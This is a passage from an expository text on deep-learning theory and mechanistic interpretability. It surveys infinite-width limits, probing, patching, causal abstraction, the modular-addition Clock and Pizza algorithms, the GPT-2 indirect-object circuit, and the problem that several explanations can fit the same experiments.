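In a network with one hidden layer of n units, dividing the output by √n keeps it a moderate size. Training moves each weight by about 1/√n, which changes the output by about 1/√n times that, or 1/n. Together, the n movements change the output by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The output's slopes with respect to the weights also change during training, but this affects the output by at most about 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million units. As n goes to infinity, this effect vanishes, and the output changes linearly with the weights, at rates set by the slopes at the start of training.

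Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, combined these slopes into a function of two inputs, called the kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. They proved that in the limit the kernel is the same for every random seed and stays constant during training. If the loss is the squared error, the network's output then follows a linear equation with a known solution. A theorist can then calculate these networks' average output for any input after training, without training any of them.

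However, Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden activation changes less during training as the width grows. The output still changes because many tiny changes add up, but in the wide limit the hidden layers keep the random features they started with. No unit could gradually come to detect a fisherman's fingers, and the pair of units that keeps the running maximum in ARC's 432-parameter network could not form. For this reason, Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, call the limit "a poor model of deep neural networks". They add that the choice of learning algorithm does not affect the result in the limit, although it does in practice.

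Roberts and Yaida correct the infinite-network approximation much as one corrects the formula for a pendulum with a large swing. They treat the infinite network as the first term of a series in powers of 1/n, where n is the width, and calculate the next term, in which hidden features do change during training. The size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width. For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, the ratio is 0.01, so the first and second corrections should be on the order of 1% and 0.01%. If the ratio is far above 1, networks with different random seeds differ so much that the method fails. Roberts and Yaida say they checked all their formulas by experiment, but they print none of the plots because readers can easily run the checks themselves.

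Other theorists keep the infinite width but divide the output by n instead of √n. Each weight then has to move by a substantial amount however wide the network is, and hidden features change even in the limit. The scale of the output matters for ordinary networks too. Chizat and colleagues showed this in a 2019 experiment that Simon and colleagues repeat. They trained a network with 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three units, multiplying the larger network's output by a constant. When the constant was 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. When it was 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

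So infinite width does not by itself stop a network from learning features. But the lazy limit is so easy to solve because its features stay fixed. Rich networks are non-linear in both their inputs and their weights, and Simon and colleagues say that theorists have solved only special cases and have no general method.

The rich scaling nevertheless lets developers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with transformers of several widths. The best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under the rich scaling. The underlying theory describes the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

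### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and his co-authors argue that results like these are the start of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would be more like physics than pure mathematics, making approximate predictions of average quantities that experiments can test. Besides solvable networks, limits and rules for training settings, they cite simple laws that researchers found by measurement and behaviour that many different networks share.

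In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the whole training set for every step. The largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. Part of this measured law has a short derivation. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is about ½λw², where w is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. Gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. For η = 0.01, that happens when the curvature is above 200.

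Theorists can now explain why the curvature stays at this level. Once the weights begin to swing from side to side, the third-order terms of the loss push them towards flatter regions. It is less clear why the curvature rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

Scaling laws are harder to explain. The test loss of large networks falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters, but nobody can reliably derive the exponents for realistic networks. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, calls deriving them a good test for a theory because each exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training together. The researcher also says he has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. This is a serious gap because the strengths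 of the modes in a deep linear network come entirely from the data.

Some image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which is evidence that different networks share behaviour. The internal representations of language models and vision models also seem to become more alike as the models improve, although Simon and colleagues note that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If very different networks do end up alike, something they share probably explains it, and that explanation may be simpler than any one of the networks.

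Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that a computation happens in a few identifiable components, and that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. A theory of learning could show when training produces networks that fit these assumptions. It could also explain why a particular mechanism forms, much as evolution explains why an animal has a certain organ. Theorists don't yet agree on a definition of a feature, and Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems.

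In return, interpretability gives theorists things to explain. One is the induction head, a part of a transformer that helps it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Another is the appearance of sine and cosine waves in networks trained on certain kinds of arithmetic. Theorists have since built simplified models of both. The experiments came first, as they did with Galileo's rule for the pendulum.

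*Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, objects that most of this work derives phenomena that were already known. Its author grants that the rules for training settings are useful but says that people can also find them by trial or with toy models. He adds that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". The objection about known phenomena is somewhat harsh, because Saxe and colleagues' predictions about depth and orthogonal starting weights went beyond fitting known curves. The objection about algorithms is mostly right. Simon and colleagues do want their theory to cover hidden representations and final weights, but through coarse statistics.

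### What the simplifications remove

Judged by the five tests, the theory of deep linear networks does well at giving reasons and answering what-if questions. It explains the plateau and shows that starting u at one thousandth instead of one millionth would halve the time to learn a mode of strength 1. A person can also grasp its main result, that the network learns stronger patterns first and in steps. Its scope includes every dataset and network that meets its assumptions, even ones nobody has tried, but no network in practical use is linear.

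The theory does worst on the error bound because, unlike the derivation for the pendulum, it gives no limit on its error for a tanh network. A researcher has to train the network to find out how well the predicted curve fits, and training already produces the curve she wanted to predict. If she relies on the theory for the next network because it worked for the last ten, her evidence is inductive, even though the theory itself is a derivation. Roberts and Yaida's ratio of depth to width is better because it indicates in advance roughly how large the error should be, but it does not guarantee that the error will stay within a limit.

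Physicists also have to check their ideal pendulum against real ones. The ideal pendulum leaves out friction but still swings, because gravity and inertia cause the swing. Similarly, the plateau in training comes from layers multiplying one another, so it still appears when a theorist removes the non-linear step.

Deep linear networks lose other behaviour of nonlinear networks, such as the ability to learn exclusive-or. With the inputs and answers written as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, neither input is correlated with the answer, since each value of x₁ occurs equally often with each answer, and the same is true of x₂. Every mode therefore has strength 0, and the equation becomes u′ = −2u². However long a deep linear network trains, its output only shrinks towards 0 for all four inputs, whereas two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem.

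Jacot and colleagues' results imply that an infinitely wide lazy network can learn exclusive-or. It does so by slightly adjusting countless random units, so training never produces a unit with a distinct job, such as h₂ has in the nine-parameter network. Little is lost by this simplification when the question is why wide networks fit their training data, but it leaves out the process by which a trained network comes to have its features. The relevant theory for studying that process is that of rich networks, and Simon and colleagues put the search for simple, solvable models of deep non-linear learning first on their list of open problems.

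## How experiments on a network's internals are meant to explain it

Theories of training don't describe what a particular unit does in a finished network, so researchers find out by experiment. It is hard to see how such experiments could explain anything on Hempel's account of explanation, because an experimenter who switches off a unit is not deducing the result from a law. Two later accounts give experiments a larger role.

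### Interventions and mechanisms

The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to knowledge of what would change if someone intervened. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), his criterion is that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. This criterion shows why the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height.

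The other account, from philosophers known as the new mechanists, is that scientists explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of the system that produces it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. To explain why a clock's minute hand turns once an hour, for example, a clockmaker describes the gears, their sizes and which gear drives which. The two accounts fit together because changing the parts one at a time is a good way to learn what each contributes.

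Millière and Buckner want a mechanistic explanation to describe what a network does in steps, such as "find the repeated name and ignore it". The explanation should hold for many inputs and show how the output would differ if a step changed. A complete formula for the network is not enough. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that a phrase like "it only multiplies matrices" could settle what mechanisms a network contains.

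Networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment. Woodward's criterion requires changing one thing while everything else stays fixed. Biologists can rarely do this, but someone with a network's weights can do it by changing a single activation.

### Studying a network like an organism

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms. They describe three activities. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts back together to check whether they produce the behaviour.

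The main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah's group generated images that strongly activate particular neurons (units) and sorted the neurons by what each seemed to respond to. Some appeared to respond to curves. The group then traced the weights back from these neurons towards the input and found a circuit spanning five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into clean curves.

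A rival explanation was that the neurons recognise a few particular curved objects. To test this, Olah's group drew artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to all of them. One member of the group also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using the algorithm they thought the trained one used, and it responded to images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

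Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. ARC's handmade network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers is right 99% of the time, but the trained network has too few units to work as the handmade one does. The evidence is stronger for the handmade curve detectors, because Olah's group had also traced the trained weights and copied their structure.

Kästner and Crook reject the objection that a network with billions of parameters is too complex for anyone to take apart. They argue that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, because patterns recur. In InceptionV1, for example, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles. Kästner and Crook also respond to the worry that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. They say this is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only find out by trying. Williams, Oldenburg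 and colleagues add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers shouldn't expect a single correct division. Biologists similarly study cells, organs and whole animals, and which matters most depends on what they want to know.

Kästner and Crook expect such experiments to help people predict how a network will behave in new situations. For example, the image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

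### What a probe can show

Experiments on a network's internals support claims of different strengths. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience and describes the gaps between one kind of claim and the next.

The weakest claim about a network's internals is that they contain some piece of information. To test it, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one place in the network, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them, such as whether a word is singular or plural. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property.

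Even when a probe can read information from a network, the network may not use it. Suppose the exclusive-or network had a third hidden unit that copied x₁ and had a weight of 0 into the output. A probe could read x₁ from this unit perfectly, but the unit couldn't affect any answer. Hu and colleagues report that real networks can also encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the network relies on the information.

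Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. As Millière and Buckner report, probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. The probes alone did not show whether the network used this information to predict moves. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

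### What patching can show

Activation patching is the standard way to find out whether a component matters. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities. The researcher first gives a language model the text "The capital of France is" and saves all its activations. She then runs the model on the same text with "Germany" in place of "France", and it answers "Berlin". She runs the Germany text again, but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the France text. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to answer. By repeating this for every component, she can find the ones that matter most.

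Hu and colleagues point out that a component can matter without the researcher knowing what it does. The experimenter who held h₂ at zero in the exclusive-or network showed that h₂ mattered but was wrong about what it did. To find out what a component does, a researcher needs an input for which rival accounts predict different results. In her case, (1.5, 0) would have been such an input.

The rest of the system can also react to the intervention. If scientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing suffers at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other regions. Similarly, when researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components sometimes partly make up for it. Hu and colleagues note that the extent varies from input to input.

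### What a circuit claims

A circuit is a claim about how several components work together. Researchers represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They pick out the part they think produces a particular behaviour, disable the rest, and measure the circuit's faithfulness by how much of the behaviour remains.

Researchers can know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, activity in neurons on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not return in time. They concluded that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one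 side alone could have established.

### Causal abstraction

The strongest claim is that a network carries out the steps of a particular algorithm. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) define this claim precisely, using a network that adds three digits, x, y and z.

One possible algorithm first computes S₁ = x + y, keeps a copy w = z, and then returns S₁ + w. The hypothesis is that the network holds S₁ in one group of units, L₁, and w in another group, L₂. Geiger and colleagues test it with an interchange intervention, which swaps in activations from a different input:

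1. Choose two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).
2. In the algorithm, run the first input but give S₁ the value it has for the second, which is 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12.
3. In the network, run the first input but replace the activations at L₁ with those from the second.
4. Check that the network also returns 12.

If L₁ held the sum of all three numbers, the network would return 15. If it held only x, the network would return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. So the swap can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outputs when nothing is swapped.

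The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree for every pair of inputs, both when the researcher swaps L₁ and when she swaps L₂. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer can check all one million pairs for each location. For this network, the experiment can therefore amount to a proof by cases. The proof would not cover numbers above 9 or show how the network computes x + y.

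Causal abstraction also avoids the weakness of probing. Suppose a probe can read z from L₁ as well as x + y. Replacing L₁'s value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (1, 2, 8) should still give 6, because S₁ doesn't depend on z. If the output is 6, whatever L₁ contains about z doesn't affect the answer.

In larger networks, the match is usually only approximate, and researchers report the percentage of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) shows the difficulty with a similar task. It tests GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. By a given layer, the model might have added none of the numbers, any two of them, or all three, and hypotheses like these can be only partly faithful. Geiger and colleagues studied networks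 that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network that was right 88% of the time partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, while one that was right 46% of the time showed no match.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known fully described mechanism is that of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it does the addition.

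The network's input is two numbers and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions of the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and two further matrices turn it into a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the ARC network that nobody has fully explained. But it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of them.

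The algorithm treats numbers as angles. Imagine a circle with 113 equally spaced marks. To add a and b, start at 0, turn by a marks and then by b more. Going past the top takes care of the modulus automatically. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, each number counts for k marks instead of one, so a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
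2. The attention heads and ReLU units combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and the corresponding formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the last matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for its different frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which always happens when c is the right answer. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, a + b − c is 113, so the angle at frequency k is exactly k turns.

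The network needs more than one frequency because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one on a single circle. At frequency 14, for example, the answer 15 scores 0.998 for the sum above, while the right answer scores 1. Nanda and colleagues found that this network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer has a total of 5, while 15 has only 1.4 because it scores lower on the other circles.

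Their first evidence comes from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In the transform of the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. Five of these also appear at the other end of the network, where the product of the last two matrices maps the 512 units to the 113 answers. This map consists almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its total size.

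The activations fit the same account. If the network uses this algorithm, certain combinations of ReLU units should equal a constant times cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Such a formula explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each of the ten combinations that the last matrices use. At frequency 14, for example, the cosine combination was 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), plus smaller terms, so the two coefficients were nearly equal, as the algorithm requires.

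Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to see whether these patterns mattered. When they kept only the ten combinations in the activations of the ReLU units, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly raised the loss, whereas removing all the others lowered it by 70%.

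Some of this evidence is already deductive. The findings about the matrices come from arithmetic on the weights, without running the network on any input. The form of the last matrices and a trigonometric identity also imply that, if the ReLU units supply cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the right answer scores highest for every a and b. The activations do come from running the network, but Nanda and colleagues could run it on every possible pair, so they did not need to generalise to unobserved pairs.

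The explanation is weakest for the middle of the network, where Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the ReLU units' recorded activations instead of deriving from the weights how the units multiply cosines together. They found that 433 of the 512 units closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 units have no such description, and Nanda and colleagues did not prove a limit on how much the unexplained remainder could affect an answer. Several of their replacements also improved the network. The algorithm is slightly better at addition than the network is, so it leaves out some of what the network does.

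Still, the result does well on the tests of reason and graspability, and it helped Nanda and colleagues explain how the network learned. The network got every training example right early on, but did badly on new pairs until it suddenly improved after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a phenomenon called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular algorithm over the next 8,000, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed what the network had memorised. From the outputs alone, the network would have seemed to learn the rule all at once. Nanda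 and colleagues could not, however, predict when the improvement would come.

The description is best supported for the one network they analysed in detail. They found broadly the same thing in networks with other sizes and moduli, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result for modulus 113. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other training settings led to different mechanisms.

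Finding such an algorithm also depends on looking for the right kind of pattern. Transformers can learn to multiply modulo 113 too, and earlier researchers had concluded that they do so in a messier way, using all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to their use of the wrong Fourier transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. Arranging the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents. This illustrates Hu and colleagues' point that the choice of measurement affects every later conclusion.

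### Who gets the drink?

GPT-2 small learned to predict text from the internet, not to solve a neat mathematical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This was then the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

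Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used a refined form of patching that replaces only what one attention head sends along chosen paths, to separate the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences that had the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so there was no right answer.

The researchers found three heads that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended to some other name. That name was among the top five results over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Four more heads reduce the copying heads' attention to "John", and others detect that "John" has occurred twice. Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated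 one and output the other.

The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the activations of all other heads with averages. The gap between the logits fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original size. By this measure, the circuit is fairly faithful.

The evidence that the circuit is complete is weaker. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three copying heads, they expected the model to fail, but the gap between the logits fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a stricter test in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. When they chose the heads at random, the results were similar. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the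 results differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the entire effect they wanted to explain. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does with the altered text.

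The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole components, and finds that such choices have a large effect on the score.

Researchers now often use a program to pick out the most important connections. The number they need depends heavily on how faithful they want the circuit to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured this for the same task in two versions of a model, one of them trained adversarially, that is, on inputs altered to cause mistakes:

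| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard model | Connections, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the standard model, going from 85% to 95% takes 16 times as many connections. A person can follow 26 heads in seven groups, but not 16,000 individual connections. An explanation of this behaviour may therefore be short partly because it leaves out the hardest 10% or 15%. The adversarially trained model needs far fewer connections at 95%, so the task alone does not determine the number, and developers may be able to train networks that are easier to explain.

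### Tracing a single answer

Wang and colleagues did a great deal of work by hand to study one type of sentence. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from any single prompt, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The method produces an attribution graph, which Anthropic says can "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from a particular prompt to the response (quoted in Willison, 2025). The graph's nodes are features, recurring patterns of activation that a second network has learned to detect, so the graph's reliability also depends on that of the second network. Anthropic found, for instance, that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

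Anthropic's researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their interpretability research, that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They also say that the examples they present are successes. Even a graph that is right in every detail covers only one prompt. A researcher who concludes that the model handles similar prompts in the same way is again reasoning inductively, and she needs interventions on those prompts to check.

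## When several explanations fit the same experiments

An intervention can rule out an explanation of a network, but several explanations may fit the results of every intervention a researcher tries. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the parameters of a model. A parameter is identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose a courier always weighs two parcels together and gets 5 kilograms. The parcels could weigh 2 and 3 kilograms, or 1 and 4, and weighing them together again won't show which. Only their total weight is identifiable from these measurements. To find the separate weights, the courier needs a different measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone.

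*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "identifiable" to explanations of networks. In the paper, an explanation consists of an algorithm and a statement of which parts of the network carry out its steps. It is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard of validity. Two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

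Two explanations can fit the same experiments on the nine-parameter exclusive-or network. For its four inputs, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the logical explanation, h₁ shows whether at least one input is on, h₂ shows whether both are, and the answer is "yes" if the first is true and the second is not. In the arithmetical explanation, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is the digit carried when adding them in binary, and the output is the count minus twice the carry. If a researcher records only whether the output is above 0.5, both explanations correctly predict the result of every possible swap of h₁ or h₂ among the four inputs. She can tell them apart by recording the output as a number. Running the network on (1, 0) with h₁ set to its value for (1, 1) gives 2, as the arithmetical explanation predicts, while the logical one predicts 1.

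### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could search through the candidate explanations. In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes exclusive-or from two slightly noisy inputs. They searched in two ways, which correspond to the two main strategies in interpretability.

The first strategy starts with a circuit. The computer ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. It then searched for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". An interpretation was valid if some division of the unit's activations into zeros and ones matched what the gate would return, given the interpretations of the units before it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in all, an average of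 about 536 each.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas for exclusive-or: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each, they looked for groups of units that could hold the formula's intermediate values, and required the network and the formula to agree on every swap. They found 159 matches between a formula and the network, with at least one for each formula.

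They then repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true numbers for the first strategy are higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits to save time.

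These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit passes the first test if it can do the task alone, even if the rest of the network does the same thing in parallel. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, two explanations that each describe one copy are both correct, and they conflict only if each is meant to be complete. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation has to account for the whole network and include a justification for leaving out any part of it. They doubt that preferring simple explanations would be enough, since doing so still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

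It is unclear how far the problem extends to large networks, where nobody can count the explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But small networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those that learned only one. Language models learn many tasks, which should reduce the ambiguity, but they also have far more units, which should increase it.

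### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can also use different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Others also placed the numbers on circles but used a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues call the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

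An ordinary clock face, which adds modulo 12, shows how the Pizza works. To add 1 and 3, take the midpoint of the straight line between them. Seen from the centre, it is in the direction of 2 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 is in the direction of 8 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 16, which is 4 on the clock. So all pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the network has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines are shaped like slices of pizza.

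In symbols, let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. The horizontal position of the midpoint is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the vertical position has the same form, with sines of wa, wb and w(a + b)/2. The midpoint is therefore on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. One way to double an angle t is to compute |cos t| − |sin t|, which never differs from cos 2t by more than 0.17. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), whereas the Clock has to multiply cosines together. The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

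- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest for the right answer. But the Pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are, and it fails when they are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and get low scores. The networks use several circles, which compensates for this because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

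Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the position of a and to the same change in the position of b. The responses are the same for the Pizza, because it uses only the midpoint. They usually differ for the Clock, because it multiplies one position by the other. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between a and b. They compared two networks that both got every sum right:

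| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The designs of these two networks differed only in their attention heads. An ordinary attention head gives the network a way to multiply, because it multiplies the information from each position by a weight that depends on the input. In the Pizza network, these weights were constant. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may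 use a mixture of the two algorithms. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that got every sum right had placed the numbers on circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these other algorithms.

A network that arranges numbers on a circle could therefore be using any of at least two algorithms. Unlike the courier who weighed both parcels together, Zhong and colleagues had measurements that could distinguish the algorithms, but someone had to think of the Pizza algorithm before anyone could test for it. Researchers later disagreed similarly about networks that learn other algebraic operations.

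Changing only the random seed can change the mechanism a language model uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the task Wang and colleagues had used, deciding who gets the drink. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, meaning that swapping in those heads' activations from another sentence changes the model's answer to match that sentence. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained the same way except for the seed, needed two each. When the swap had to succeed more often, some of the five needed two heads and others three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

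### Maps that can fit anything

A network may spread one piece of information over many units. To test for causal abstraction in that case, researchers first translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swap some of the coordinates and translate the result back. The translation is called an alignment map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network, under five conditions:

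1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
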